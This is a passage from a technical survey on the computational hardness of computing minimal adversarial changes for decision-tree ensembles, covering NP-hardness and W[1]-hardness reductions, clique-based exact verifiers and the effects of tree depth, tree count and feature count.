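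Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove a closely related theorem with clause trees. They study a popular method of finding explanations, which minimises the squared difference between the model's output and a target, plus a penalty for the size of the change to the input. Each of their trees outputs 0 if its clause is true and a huge number if it is false. The target is 0, so an input that makes any clause false has such a large objective value that, when the formula is satisfiable, even a very loose approximation must satisfy it. They conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of 2 to the power p(n) of the best value, for any polynomial p.

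This theorem concerns the combined objective rather than r*, and the problem is hard because it is hard to reach the target at all. The theorem also covers only yes/no features, and Artelt and colleagues describe the complexity for continuous features as largely unexplored. The argument with z applies to r* itself and works for continuous features. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) uses a similar device, with two trees per clause and one extra feature, to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an ensemble has a "glitch", a place where small input changes make its output swing abruptly.

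According to Artelt and colleagues, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) had already shown that the smallest adversarial change to a ReLU network's input, measured in the L1 norm, is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation factor better than roughly the natural logarithm of the number of neurons.

Artelt and colleagues suggest that people who want explanations should often settle for a useful change instead of the smallest one. This is sensible for someone whose loan application was rejected, since a slightly larger change than necessary can still be good advice. It is less helpful for claiming that a model is robust, because that claim depends on the smallest change.

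### The earlier proof by Cui and colleagues

Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015) proved a hardness result in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*, a year before Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph published their proof. The result covers what they call additive tree models, a class that includes both kinds of ensemble. Their problem is to find the set of actions that moves an input to a desired class with the smallest penalty. They had in mind users such as doctors and businesses, who want to know what to do about a bad prediction. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2016), including Cui, note in *Extracting Actionability from Machine Learning Models by Sub-optimal Deterministic Planning* that the problem is NP-hard even if each action changes only one feature. That version is very close to finding r*, except that domain experts set the penalty for each change.

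Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada report that Cui and colleagues reduced from DNF-MAXSAT, and that Yang and colleagues dealt with a special case in 2006. In DNF-MAXSAT, the literals in each clause are joined by "and", and the question is whether some assignment makes at least t of the K clauses true. For example, an assignment can make two of the clauses (x₁ ∧ x₂), (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) and (x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) true, but not all three, because the first two contradict each other.

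Lu, Cui and colleagues (2017) spell out such a reduction in *Extracting optimal actionable plans from additive tree models*, for a version of the problem that also rewards reaching the desired class. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if all the clause's literals are true and 0 otherwise, and the average output has to reach t/K. A single tree that outputs 0 doesn't rule out an assignment, but it is still hard to find one that makes enough clauses true.

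Their proof sets the reward and all the costs to zero, although their definition requires them to be positive. This is easy to repair, because deciding whether any set of actions reaches the threshold is NP-hard whatever the actions cost. The hardness therefore comes, as in the proof from 3-SAT, from deciding whether an input with the desired output exists, not from measuring how far away it is.

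Both groups then gave exact methods based on integer programming. Cui and colleagues wrote that existing software could solve their programs efficiently, but Lyu and colleagues later called the same method "optimal but very slow".

The two proofs have become known in different fields. Chen and colleagues, who study robustness, credit the hardness result to Kantchelian's group, while Artelt and colleagues, who survey explanations, credit it to Cui's. Kantchelian and colleagues don't mention Cui's work. They knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles, which used a genetic algorithm to disguise malicious PDF files.

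## Shallow trees: why limiting depth does not help

Limiting every tree to a few levels of splits, as practitioners often do with boosted trees, does not in general make r* easy to compute. The clause trees for 3-SAT have only three levels of splits and four leaves each, so the evasion question is NP-complete at depth three. It remains NP-complete at depth two, where each tree tests an input at most twice. The problem is easier only when every tree has a single split, and then only in some norms.

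### From three literals to two

Replacing the three-literal clauses in the 3-SAT construction with two-literal clauses makes the trees shallower, but it also makes the problem easy. If a true clause still scores +1 and a false one −m, a positive score requires every clause to hold, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a list of two-literal clauses can all hold at once. A clause such as x₁ ∨ x₂ means that if x₁ is false, x₂ must be true. Choosing a value for one variable therefore forces the values of others in a chain, and following the chains reveals any contradiction.

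The problem is hard again if only some of the clauses need to hold. MAX-2-SAT asks whether some assignment makes at least k clauses true, where each clause has at most two literals. To see that this is as hard as 3-SAT, we can replace each clause a ∨ b ∨ c by ten shorter ones, using a new variable d:

- a, b, c and d on their own,
- ¬a ∨ ¬b, ¬a ∨ ¬c and ¬b ∨ ¬c,
- a ∨ ¬d, b ∨ ¬d and c ∨ ¬d.

If at least one of a, b and c is true, the best choice of d makes seven of the ten short clauses true. If all three are false, at most six can be true. A 3-SAT formula with m clauses therefore has a satisfying assignment exactly when 7m of the 10m short clauses can be true at the same time.

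### The depth-two ensemble

An ensemble can count true clauses because it adds up the outputs of its trees. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The tree for x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ first tests whether x₁ > 0.5, and outputs 1 if so. Otherwise it tests whether x₂ > 0.5, and outputs 0 if so and 1 if not. One more tree, a single leaf with value −(k − ½), makes the total score at least +½ if k or more clauses are true, and at most −½ if fewer are.

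For example, there are four possible clauses that use both x₁ and x₂:

| (x₁, x₂) | x₁ ∨ x₂ | x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | Score if k = 3 | Score if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +½ | −½ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +½ | −½ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +½ | −½ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +½ | −½ |

Exactly three clauses hold under every assignment, so every input is positive when k = 3 and negative when k = 4. In the second case all inputs are robust at any radius, but we can't prove this by bounding each tree separately. Each clause tree can output 1, so the separate upper bounds add up to 4 − 3½ = +½, although no input scores above −½.

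The evasion question also needs a starting input with a negative score. We can set every variable to 0 and count the true clauses. If there are at least k, we have already answered the MAX-2-SAT question. Otherwise, the all-zero input has a negative score and we can start there. As with 3-SAT, the answer at L∞ radius 1 is then "yes" exactly when at least k clauses can be true at once. Placing the starting input next to the thresholds extends the result to every positive radius in L1, L2 and L∞.

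Approximating r* is no easier at depth two. The extra feature z from the earlier argument can have its own stump, which outputs m + 1 if z is above a large number R and 0 otherwise, where m is now the number of short clauses. Raising z above R then always makes the score positive, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Wang and colleagues credit Kantchelian and colleagues with proving hardness for trees of depth two or more, but the published construction uses three levels of splits, one for each variable in a clause. The discrepancy may come from counting the root as level zero. If so, neither the 3-SAT proof nor Wang and colleagues' results on stumps cover trees with two levels of splits, but the reduction from MAX-2-SAT does.

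### Majority votes

In a random forest, trees that always vote the same way can set the threshold, as they did in the reduction from 3-SAT. If s of the m clauses are true, the clause trees contribute s votes of +1 and m − s votes of −1, for a total of 2s − m. Adding 2k − 1 − m trees that always vote −1 changes the total to 2(s − k) + 1. This is at least +1 if s ≥ k and at most −1 otherwise, so there are no ties. (If 2k − 1 − m is negative, we add the corresponding number of trees that always vote +1.)

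In the example, k = 4 requires three constant trees, and every input loses the vote by three to four. With k = 3, one constant tree is enough, and every input wins by three to two. A constant tree can be a single leaf or a split with the same vote on both sides.

### When the norm does the counting

*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) gives a different proof that uses only trees of depth one and two. It considers the problem of choosing inputs that maximise an ensemble's output, such as the prices that maximise predicted profit. Mišić reduces from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices in a graph that includes at least one end of every edge. The ensemble has a yes/no feature for each vertex, which records whether the set includes it. A depth-one tree for each vertex subtracts 1 if the set includes that vertex, and a depth-two tree for each edge subtracts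 one more than the total number of vertices if the set includes neither end. Leaving an edge uncovered therefore lowers the output more than including every vertex would, so the output is highest when the set is a smallest vertex cover.

A variant of this construction shows that computing r* in L0 is hard. We can drop the stumps, because L0 already counts the vertices. Let each edge tree output −1 if the set includes neither end of the edge and 0 otherwise, and add a constant tree of +½. The score is positive only if the set covers every edge, so r* in L0, starting from the empty set, is the size of the smallest cover, which is 2 for a triangle. Finding an adversarial input is trivial here, unlike in the MAX-2-SAT construction, because including every vertex always works, but finding the nearest one is hard. If the thresholds are at 0.5 and every feature starts at 0, computing r* for the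 same ensemble is also hard in L1 and L2. In L∞, however, r* is always 0.5, because changing every feature by 0.5 gives the same distance as changing one.

### Cutting trees short

Mišić also limits depth to approximate large ensembles. The approximation uses only the splits in the top d levels of each tree and assumes that the input reaches the best leaf those splits allow. The resulting maximum may be too high, but it never increases as d grows, and it is exact at full depth. The possible error depends on how much each tree's output varies below level d.

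The same idea gives a sound but incomplete verifier, and it can improve on bounding each tree separately. For the loan applicant at (5, 6) with an L∞ radius of 1.5, the separate bounds added up to −2 and proved nothing. Suppose we take account of the root splits, with tree A first testing whether income is at most 4 and tree B whether it is at most 6. After discarding the leaves that no permitted input can reach, the lowest possible totals are

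- −1 + 2 = +1 for an income of 4 or less,
- 2 + 2 = +4 for an income between 4 and 6,
- 2 − 1 = +1 for an income above 6.

The applicant is therefore robust at this radius. With d = 1, the approximate problem is checking an ensemble of stumps, which is easy in L∞. With d = 2, the problem is NP-hard again, since cutting a depth-two tree at depth two leaves it unchanged.

Even so, in a supermarket pricing study, Mišić's exact method found provably optimal prices for eleven brands under a random forest in an average of about 205 seconds per store across 83 stores. With price steps of 50 cents instead of 5, the average fell to 12 seconds.

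### Trees with at most five nodes

Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the evasion question is NP-hard for majority votes even if every tree has at most five nodes, meaning two splits and three leaves. They measure changes in L0 and use only yes/no features. Their proof reduces from the problem of finding a group of k mutual friends, with one feature per person to show who is in the group. If there are n people, the forest has

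- n identical trees for each pair who are not friends, which vote "no" if both are in the group and "yes" otherwise,
- one tree for each person, which votes "yes" if that person is in the group,
- enough trees that always vote "no" to require a "yes" from every pair tree and from at least k of the person trees.

Take four people, where A, B and C are all friends and D is friends only with C. Two pairs are not friends, A and D, and B and D, so the forest has eight pair trees and four person trees. To look for a group of three, we add nine constant trees. This makes 21 trees, so a "yes" majority needs 11 votes.

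| Group | Pair trees voting "yes" | Person trees voting "yes" | Total "yes" votes | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 8 | 0 | 8 | no |
| C, D | 8 | 2 | 10 | no |
| B, C, D | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| A, B, C | 8 | 3 | 11 | yes |

With n copies of each pair tree, a large group cannot make up for a missing friendship. Including two people who are not friends loses four votes, and the person trees can add at most four. The starting input is the empty group, so an adversarial input exists exactly when some three people are all friends with each other.

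In each tree of this forest, at most one leaf has a different class from the others. The result also holds if every tree tests the features in the same order. The same construction shows that it is coNP-hard to decide whether a forest of such trees gives every input the same class.

Ordyniak and colleagues had already listed hardness for constant-size trees in a 2024 version of their paper. Bassan and colleagues credit that version with the result for majority votes and extend it to weighted votes, as in boosting. The extension is immediate because a majority vote is a weighted vote with equal weights. Bassan and colleagues also show that other explanation problems stay hard for constant-size trees, including computing Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. They conclude that the difficulty comes from combining the models, not from the size of each one.

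### Few deep trees or many shallow ones

Bassan and colleagues conclude from their results that "fewer but deeper trees" are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. This is because a verifier can try every way of choosing one leaf from each tree, discard the choices whose leaf boxes don't overlap, and measure the distance to the rest, which takes polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. The table shows the number of choices when 1,000 leaves are divided equally among an ensemble's trees.

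| Trees | Leaves per tree | Choices of one leaf per tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 250 | about 4 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 100 | 10²⁰ |
| 50 | 20 | about 10⁶⁵ |
| 250 | 4 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 500 | 2 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

The advantage comes from having fewer trees, since making a fixed number of trees deeper only adds leaves to choose from. Trying every choice of one leaf per tree is practical only with very few trees, because even ten trees of 100 leaves each have 10²⁰ such choices.

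The advice also leaves out the shallowest trees. The last two rows of the table have the same number of choices, but the 500 trees with two leaves are stumps. Wang and colleagues report exact polynomial-time methods for ensembles of stumps under the L0 and L∞ norms, so 500 stumps can be easier to check than 50 deeper trees. The number of choices limits how long an exhaustive search can take, but a better algorithm may not need to try them all.

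For a related problem, greater depth itself makes approximation harder. *Assortment Optimization under the Decision Forest Model* (2021) studies which products a shop should offer when a forest predicts what customers will buy. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat a certain approximation factor, which grows exponentially with the depth of the trees. By the paper's formula, this factor is about 2.9 at depth 17 and about 240 at depth 26. The result places no limit on the number of trees, so it doesn't contradict the advice.

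Converting an ensemble of many shallow trees into a few deep ones is difficult. A single tree can reproduce the ensemble exactly if a copy of the second tree is attached to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For 250 trees with four leaves each, this tree could have up to 4²⁵⁰ leaves before simplification. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* proved that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard.

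*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) takes the less drastic approach of removing trees from a boosted ensemble without changing its prediction for any input. Its method repeatedly prunes the ensemble and searches for an input on which the pruned and original versions disagree. The method always finishes, but the proven limit on the number of searches is the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Finding the smallest pruned ensemble is also NP-hard.

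The alternative is to train a new model with fewer trees, which may be less accurate. Mišić's literature review notes that averaging many trees reduces prediction error when individual trees are sensitive to their training data, and that Leo Breiman found in 1996 that such averages could be significantly better than single trees. Having fewer trees also does not make a model robust. With two deep trees, it may be possible to compute r* exactly, but r* may still be tiny.

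## Few trees or few features: the link with cliques

An exhaustive search over one leaf per tree wastes most of its time on combinations that no input can reach. Chen and colleagues described the reachable combinations as cliques in a graph, which are sets of vertices where an edge joins every pair. This description leads to an exact method that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of features, however many trees there are. A reverse construction, from cliques to ensembles, suggests that the exponent of that polynomial has to grow with the number of features.

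### From leaves to cliques

The graph has one vertex for each leaf whose box meets the permitted region, the L∞ ball of radius ε around x. An edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes of leaves in the same tree never overlap, so a clique contains at most one leaf per tree, and therefore at most K vertices if there are K trees.

Take again the loan applicant at (5, 6), and add a third tree to the lender's ensemble. Tree C outputs −½ for savings of 5 or less and +1 for higher savings. Within L∞ distance 1.5 of the applicant, income runs from 3.5 to 6.5 and savings from 4.5 to 7.5. Two leaves of each tree meet this square, which makes eight ways to choose one leaf per tree. Edges join all the leaves of different trees except the −1 leaves of trees A and B, which no single income can reach together. That leaves six cliques with three vertices:

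| Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (income up to 4) | +2 (income up to 6) | −½ | +½ |
| −1 (income up to 4) | +2 (income up to 6) | +1 | +2 |
| +2 (income above 4) | +2 (income up to 6) | −½ | +3½ |
| +2 (income above 4) | +2 (income up to 6) | +1 | +5 |
| +2 (income above 4) | −1 (income above 6) | −½ | +½ |
| +2 (income above 4) | −1 (income above 6) | +1 | +2 |

All six scores are positive, so the applicant is robust at this radius. The two combinations without an edge between trees A and B would have scored −2½ and −1.

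If several boxes overlap in pairs, they all share a point, so the graph only needs to record which pairs of leaves overlap. Most shapes lack this property. The three sides of a triangle, for example, meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies on all three. The proof for boxes starts with intervals on a line. Suppose that several intervals, each excluding its lower end and including its upper end, overlap in pairs. Let L be the largest lower end and R the smallest upper end. The interval that starts at L overlaps the one that ends at R, so L < R. Then R is above every lower end and no higher than any upper end, so it lies in all the intervals. If boxes overlap in pairs, so do their intervals on every feature. We can therefore pick a common value for each feature separately, and together these values give a point in all the boxes.

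The permitted region is also a box, with the interval from x_t − ε to x_t + ε on feature t. Every leaf in the graph intersects this box, so the smaller of R and x_t + ε lies in both this interval and all the leaves' intervals. Hence, for every K-clique, some permitted input reaches all its leaves. Conversely, the K leaves that a permitted input reaches all contain that input, so they form a K-clique. Therefore x is robust exactly when no K-clique has a score that gives the other class.

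The argument fails for the L2 ball because that ball is not a box. For example, if x = (0, 0) and the radius is 1, one leaf might require x₁ > 0.8 and another x₂ > 0.8. Each leaf intersects the ball and the two leaves overlap, but their overlap is about 1.13 from x, outside the ball. For L0, L1 and L2, a verifier can instead build the graph from all the leaves, list its K-cliques and measure the distance from x to each clique's overlap. The smallest distance to an overlap where the ensemble predicts another class is r*.

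With more than two classes, a boosted model has a separate group of trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. Chen and colleagues compare the predicted class with each rival separately. They combine the trees of both classes into one ensemble and reverse the signs of one group's leaf values, so the score changes sign when the rival's total exceeds that of the predicted class. Each comparison involves twice as many trees as a single class has.

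### Listing the cliques

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues combines the trees one at a time. It compares each leaf of the first tree with each leaf of the second and keeps the overlaps. Every overlap is also a box, so the algorithm can compare it with the leaves of the third tree in the same way. In the example, trees A and B have three overlaps, and comparing these with the leaves of tree C gives six.

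The list never gets shorter, because every box on it contains some permitted input, and that input reaches a leaf of the next tree. No intermediate list is therefore longer than the final one, so the procedure is fast whenever the number of K-cliques is small.

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues stop the merging early. They divide the trees into small groups, list the cliques within each group and add up the groups' worst scores. The resulting verifier is sound, because every K-clique contains a clique from each group, but it is incomplete. Larger groups give tighter bounds, and a single group containing all the trees gives the exact answer. With smaller groups, the bound also depends on which trees are grouped together. If trees A and B form a group, its lowest score is +1, and tree C can subtract at most ½, so the bound of +½ certifies the applicant. If trees A and C form the group,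 its lowest score is −1½, and tree B can subtract another 1, so the bound of −2½ does not certify the applicant. The published method groups trees that are next to each other in the ensemble.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) criticise this procedure in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* for taking a few very slow steps, most of which do not improve the bound. Their own search extends one partial clique at a time, always the one with the best rating. The rating is the partial clique's score plus the most extreme output that each remaining tree could still contribute, counting only leaves that overlap the partial clique's box. In the example, a search for the lowest score begins with tree A. Its −1 leaf overlaps only the +2 leaf of tree B, so its rating is −1 + 2 − ½ = +½. Its +2 leaf has the rating 2 − 1 − ½ = +½. Neither leaf can lead to a negative score, so the search proves robustness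 without building a complete clique.

The ratings are valid bounds at every stage, so a user can stop the search at any time and still have a guarantee. Both methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

### Counting combinations when there are few features

The number of K-cliques is at most n^K if each tree has n leaves. When there are few features, the theory of boxicity, which Fred Roberts introduced in 1969, gives a much lower limit. The boxicity of a graph is the smallest number of dimensions in which we can draw its vertices as boxes so that two boxes overlap exactly when an edge joins their vertices. A ring of four vertices has boxicity 2 because four rectangles can overlap in a ring, like the sides of a picture frame, but four intervals on a line cannot.

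Computing the boxicity of a graph is NP-hard, and even deciding whether it is at most two is NP-complete, according to Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan in *Geometric representation of graphs in low dimension using axis parallel boxes*. A verifier does not have to compute the boxicity, because the leaf boxes already represent the graph in d dimensions, where d is the number of features. The boxicity is therefore at most d.

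Chandran and colleagues note that a graph with m vertices and boxicity d has only O((2m)^d) maximal cliques, which are cliques that no further vertex can join. The m boxes that represent the vertices have at most 2m interval ends in each dimension. The boxes in a clique share a common region, and each coordinate of its lower corner is one of these ends, so there are at most (2m)^d possible corners. Two different maximal cliques cannot have the same corner, because all the boxes that contain it overlap and would form one larger clique.

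In the leaf graph every maximal clique has K vertices, for the same reason that the algorithm's list never gets shorter. The graph has at most Kn vertices, and so Chen and colleagues arrive at a running time of

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The second term is polynomial for any fixed number of features.

A more direct count gives a smaller upper bound. K trees with n leaves each have K(n − 1) splits in total. If feature t has m_t thresholds, they cut its range into m_t + 1 intervals. Together, the thresholds cut the input space into (m₁ + 1) × … × (m_d + 1) cells, and every tree's output is constant within a cell. This product is largest when the thresholds are spread evenly over the features, so there are at most (K(n − 1)/d + 1)^d cells. Evaluating the ensemble once in each cell that meets the permitted region answers the evasion question without building a graph.

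The table shows the three limits for 100 trees with 64 leaves each.

| Features d | n^K | (2Kn)^d | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 10⁷ |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ | 10⁴¹ | 10²⁸ |
| 44 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁸⁰ | 10⁹⁵ |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ | 5 × 10⁴¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |

A computer can check every cell when there are two features but not when there are ten, even though the running time is still polynomial in the size of the ensemble. The limit on the number of cells is the lower of the two simple counts when there are fewer features than trees, and both counts are n^K when there are as many features as trees.

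The models that Chen and colleagues trained show how quickly these guarantees stop being useful as models grow. Their standard model for breast-cancer data had ten features but only four trees, with at most 64 leaves each, so there are fewer than 17 million combinations of leaves to try. Their diabetes model had eight features and 20 trees of depth 5, which allows at most about 10¹⁵ cells and 10³⁰ combinations of leaves. Their model for a physics dataset had 28 features and 300 trees of depth 8, and even the smaller of these two limits is then about 10⁹⁶.

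These are worst-case limits, and the number of cliques near a given input may be far lower. A feature drops out of the count if none of its thresholds lies within the permitted range, so a small radius can leave few features that matter. Some ensembles do reach the limits. K stumps that each split on a different feature have 2^K reachable combinations. In their graph, each leaf has an edge to every other leaf except the one in the same stump, and Roberts showed that such graphs have the highest possible boxicity, half the number of vertices. The L∞ question is still easy for stumps, so a large number of cliques does not by itself make the problem hard.

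### Fixed-parameter tractable, XP and W[1]

A running time of n^K is polynomial for each fixed K, but every extra tree multiplies it by n. Parameterized complexity is about whether the exponent has to depend on the chosen parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × S^c, where k is the parameter, S is the size of the input, f is any computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The problem is in the larger class XP if some algorithm solves it in time S^f(k), so the exponent may grow with k.

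Finding a vertex cover of at most k vertices is fixed-parameter tractable. An algorithm can pick any edge with neither end chosen and try adding each end in turn, since at least one must be in the cover. It repeats this until every edge is covered or k vertices have been chosen. This gives at most 2^k branches, each taking polynomial time. For k = 20, that is about a million branches, whatever the size of the graph.

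Nobody knows a comparable method for finding a clique of size k. Trying every set of k vertices takes about N^k steps in a graph with N vertices, which puts the problem in XP. The class W[1] consists of the problems that reduce to clique by a parameterized reduction. Such a reduction must run in fixed-parameter time, and the new parameter may depend only on the old one. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique reduces to it in this way. A W[1]-hard problem is not fixed-parameter tractable unless all of W[1] is, which most researchers doubt.

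Bounding some parameters does not even put a problem in XP, unless P = NP. The number of colours in graph colouring is one example, because deciding whether three colours are enough is already NP-complete. Bounding only the size of each tree in an ensemble does not help either, because checking robustness is already hard when every tree has constant size.

The two terms in the running time of Chen and colleagues' algorithm put exact verification in XP when parameterized by either the number of trees or the number of features. The next construction shows that the problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable for either parameter, or even for both together.

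### From cliques to ensembles

The construction starts from a version of the clique problem that is also W[1]-hard. The vertices come in k groups of N, and the task is to choose one vertex from each group so that an edge joins every pair of chosen vertices.

The ensemble has one numeric feature per group. Thresholds at 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to N − 0.5 divide each feature's range into N intervals, one for each vertex in the group. Every input therefore specifies exactly one vertex from every group.

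Each pair of groups has one tree. The tree uses N − 1 splits to find the chosen vertex of the first group and, below each of the N results, another N − 1 splits to find that of the second. Each of its N² leaves outputs 1 if an edge joins the two chosen vertices and 0 if not. An additional constant tree outputs ½ minus the number of pairs. The total score is +½ if all the pair trees output 1, which happens exactly when the chosen vertices form a clique, and at most −½ otherwise.

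A small example has three groups of vertices, {a₁, a₂}, {b₁, b₂} and {c₁, c₂}, and the edges a₁b₁, a₂b₂, b₁c₂, b₂c₂, a₁c₁ and a₂c₂. There are three pair trees, so the constant tree subtracts 2½.

| Chosen vertices | Tree for a and b | Tree for b and c | Tree for a and c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁, c₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |
| a₁, b₁, c₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| a₁, b₂, c₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1½ |
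| a₁, b₂, c₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1½ |
| a₂, b₁, c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2½ |
| a₂, b₁, c₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −½ |
| a₂, b₂, c₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1½ |
| a₂, b₂, c₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | +½ |

The only positive inputs are those that encode the triangle a₂, b₂, c₂. The starting input (1, 1, 1) encodes a₁, b₁ and c₁. To make it positive, we must raise all three features above 1.5, so r* in L∞ is 0.5. If we delete the edge b₂c₂, the last score falls to −½ and every input is robust at every radius.

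Choosing any two non-adjacent vertices from different groups gives a negative starting input. If there are no such vertices, every choice is a clique and the problem is trivial. We can put the thresholds as close together as we like, so all the choices lie within any given positive radius in L1, L2 or L∞. In L0, a radius of k allows every feature to change.

The ensemble has k features and k(k − 1)/2 + 1 trees, and both depend only on k. An algorithm that answered the evasion question in time f(K + d) × S^c would therefore find cliques in fixed-parameter time. So the problem is W[1]-hard even when the parameter is the total number of trees and features. A model with ten features and 46 trees can encode the search for a clique of size ten in a graph of any size, because its trees can have any number of leaves.

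No algorithm with a running time of this form can approximate r* within a fixed factor in L1, L2 or L∞ either, unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. The proof adds the feature z from the approximation argument for general ensembles, which ensures that a distant adversarial input always exists and increases the number of features by only one.

### Can the exponent be smaller than d?

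W[1]-hardness does not rule out a running time such as S^√d, which would be far better than S^d for large d. Researchers usually argue against such a running time by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(cn). This hypothesis implies that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time f(k) × N^o(k), where o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k, such as √k.

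The construction carries this limit over to ensembles. It has d = k features and its size S is roughly k²N², so a verifier that ran in time f(d) × S^o(d) would find cliques in time g(k) × N^o(k) for some function g. Under the hypothesis, the exponent d in (2Kn)^d therefore cannot be reduced to o(d). The conclusion is weaker for the number of trees, K, because the construction uses about k²/2 trees and so rules out only exponents that grow more slowly than √K.

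This lower bound depends on the hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is false, a verifier with exponent o(d) would give a much faster algorithm for clique, because the link between the two problems is unconditional.

The W[1]-hardness of exact verification does not depend on the hypothesis either. The hypothesis implies that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, but that could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

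### Yes/no features

The published hardness proofs for a bounded number of trees use yes/no features, one for each vertex of the graph. In the proof behind Theorem 27 of Ordyniak and colleagues, the vertices again come in k groups, with one tree for each pair of groups. Each of these trees votes "yes" only if the input selects exactly one vertex from each of its two groups and an edge joins them. The ensemble also contains constant trees that always vote "no", one fewer than the number of pair trees, so a "yes" majority requires every pair tree to vote "yes". For k = 10, this takes 45 pair trees and 44 constant trees, or 89 in total.

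The starting input selects no vertices, and selecting a clique requires k changes. The theorem therefore shows that the evasion question in L0 is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of trees plus the number of permitted changes, even if every tree tests the features in the same order.

This proof needs an unlimited number of features, because d yes/no features give only 2^d inputs, and trying them all is a fixed-parameter algorithm. The numeric construction needs only k features because each can have many thresholds. If every feature has at most m thresholds, there are at most (m + 1)^d cells, so exact verification is fixed-parameter tractable with d and m together as the parameter.

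Bassan and colleagues show that checking whether a given set of fixed features guarantees the prediction is coW[1]-complete, again with the number of trees as the parameter. The opposite question, whether changing the other features can flip the class, is therefore exactly as hard as clique.

To show that the problem is no harder, they reduce it to clique with a graph much like the one Chen and colleagues use. They remove the branches that contradict the fixed features and keep only the leaves that vote for the other class. An edge joins two leaves of different trees if their paths do not conflict. With five trees, the class can flip exactly when three of these leaves form a clique, since the remaining two trees may vote either way. If the trees' votes have different weights, they look for a clique in each set of trees that could outvote the rest, of which there are at most 2^K. This requires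 each tree to have a fixed weight, so it does not directly cover boosted trees whose leaves hold many different values.

For majority votes, the same reduction works for the L∞ evasion question, because an L∞ ball is also a box and the proof about pairwise overlaps still applies.

Finding the minimum number of features to change may be harder. Bassan and colleagues show that this problem is W[1]-hard and lies in W[P], a larger class defined with Boolean circuits of any depth, but they do not determine its exact class. This gap probably remains because the number of changes depends on the whole set of leaves and cannot be worked out from pairs alone. Two leaves that each require three changes may together require from three to six, depending on how many changes they share. This difficulty does not arise in L∞, where the distance to an overlap is the largest of the distances to the separate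 leaves.

Having few models in an ensemble helps only because the models are trees. Bassan and colleagues prove that both problems are already hard for ensembles of two linear models, each of which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. They reduce from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a target T. One model can test whether the selected numbers add up to at least T, and the other whether they add up to at most T. Each test is easy to pass alone, but a selection passes both only if its sum is exactly T. Subset sum has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, so this particular reduction needs large weights.

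### Bounding both trees and leaves

Exact verification is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter includes both the number of trees, K, and the number of leaves per tree, n. There are at most n^K combinations of leaves to check, and this limit depends only on the parameter. The rest of the input, such as the number of features and the digits in the thresholds, affects only the time needed to check each combination, which is polynomial. For example, five trees with eight leaves each have 32,768 combinations, however many features the data have. These trees have only 35 splits in total, so they can use at most 35 features.

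This does not conflict with the W[1]-hardness for the number of trees and features combined. In the numeric construction, each pair tree has N² leaves, and N can be as large as the graph requires. The hardness comes from encoding a large table of edges in a few big trees. Limiting the leaves rules out such a table, just as limiting the thresholds per feature does.

Ordyniak and colleagues prove a stronger result for majority votes over yes/no features, where it is enough to bound the number of trees and the number of leaves of the rarer class in each tree. For example, a fraud detector could have five trees, each with thousands of leaves but only three leaves labeled "fraud". Their proof turns the forest into a Boolean circuit with a single majority gate and applies a general theorem about circuits with a simple structure.

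The benefit for this detector is clearest when we look for a change to a legitimate transaction that makes the forest predict fraud. At least three trees have to vote "fraud", and each tree has three leaves that do so. There are ten ways to choose three trees and 27 ways to choose one of these leaves from each, which makes 270 combinations. If the boxes of the three chosen leaves overlap, the forest predicts fraud throughout the overlap, however the other two trees vote. The verifier only has to measure the distance from the transaction to each overlap and can ignore the thousands of other leaves.

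## Ensembles of one-split trees: the norm decides

If every tree in an ensemble is a stump, r* is easy to compute in L∞ and L0, however many trees and features there are. In L1 and L2, computing it is NP-hard, but in a weaker sense than for deeper trees.

### One step function per feature

Each stump tests a single feature, so we can add up all the stumps that test the same feature. Suppose three stumps test a loan applicant's income, x₁:

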